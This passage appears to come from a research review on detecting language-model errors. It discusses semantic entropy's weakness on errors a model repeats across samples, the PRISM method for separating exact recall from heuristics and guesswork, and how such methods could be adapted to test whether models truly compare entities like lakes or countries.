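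*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that models repeated in all 15 samples. It measured how often semantic entropy ranked a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. The rate was 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples and 36% to 54% for repeated errors, compared with 50% for guessing. The low rate for repeated errors follows partly from the definition of entropy, since an answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy.

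More importantly, they found that repeated errors did not become rarer in larger models, while other errors did. The errors that remain in a large model are therefore harder to find this way. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a separate test in which Llama 3 8B gave an identical answer all ten times for about 12% of its false answers.

Asking a second model helps more. Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. Tan and colleagues also improved detection by training a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer. But their questions had many possible wrong answers, whereas a comparison has only one, so any two models that get it wrong will agree. Two models may also share a preference for famous names. Agreement between models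 is therefore only weak evidence that a comparison is right, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

### Sorting answers with PRISM

A tester who can see a model's probabilities can score each statement against its reversed twin, and can also sort the model's answers by their likely source. PRISM, a method that Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed for single facts, does this sorting. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where the author was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. PRISM uses three criteria:

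1. The prompt asks for a fact, and the model's prediction is the right kind of thing, such as a place for a question about birthplace.
2. The prediction is stable, meaning that it is among the model's three likeliest next words for at least five wordings of the question.
3. The prediction comes from memory and not from a surface cue. Filters look for cues in the person's name, in the wording of the prompt, and in words that the subject and the answer share.

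The criteria give four categories, and the researchers collected clear examples of each.

| Category | Asks for a fact? | Stable? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | No | Not tested | Wikipedia sentences with an ordinary next word |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | Little-known subjects, with an answer that appears for only one wording |
| Heuristics | Yes | Yes | Invented subjects, with one detected cue |
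| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | Subjects with many page views, a correct answer and no detected cue |

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study factual recall. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on a cue and that 478 were exact recall. About 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised, and some of these also had a cue. But the filters show only that a cue was available, not that the model used it. A model might have stored Lindgren's birthplace even though it could have guessed it from her name.

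The four categories also differed inside the models. The researchers disrupted the activations for the subject's name, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. For exact recall, the effect peaked in the middle layers at the end of the name. Guesswork and heuristics showed no such peak, but a mixture of all three in roughly equal parts did. An average over mixed answers can therefore look like recall even when two thirds of the answers are something else. A small classifier identified the category from these measurements 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random guessing.

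PRISM's filters miss some cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 stable answers about invented subjects in which the filters detected no cues. For instance, it linked the invented Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

All three PRISM criteria would have to change for comparisons. The prediction should be one of the two entities. The model's first choice should stay the same across wordings and in both orders, and reverse when the question asks for the smaller entity, since being among the top three words means little when there are only two options. Invented names would be a good test for cues. If a model always ranks "Lake Avelo" above "Lake Tosk", it can't be using stored areas, and the preference for vowels that Blumer and colleagues found might be the cause.

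Fame is the hardest part of PRISM to adapt to comparisons. PRISM treats a subject's page views as a sign that the model has memorised facts about it, but in a comparison the model can use fame as a shortcut. To test exact recall, it would be better to choose pairs of well-known entities in which the larger one is less famous, as with France and Brazil. The model should also state values that rank the pair correctly. These conditions would still leave unmeasured cues, and they would exclude wrong answers that come from comparing inaccurate values.

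### Changing the model and searching its training text

A tester with access to the weights can change one lake's area inside the model and see which comparisons change. If the answers rest on stored values, comparisons of the lake's area should change to match, while those of its depth should stay the same. The PRISM results are a reason to sort the answers first and test the pairs that seem to rest on stored values separately, because guesses and shortcuts could otherwise hide the effect.

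A tester who has the training text can count how often each name appears in it instead of relying on page views. The tester can also search for sentences that compare a pair directly, and test only pairs without one. The search should cover other names for the items and other wordings of the comparison, because a missed sentence would make memorisation look like knowledge.

The training text can help explain why a model fails these tests. Chan and colleagues think that OLMo-2's 1B and 7B versions lacked the capacity to learn to compare countries from ordinary text, which contains few useful comparisons. But their own, much smaller models learned from text with more comparisons, so a small model that fails might pass after training on more comparisons.
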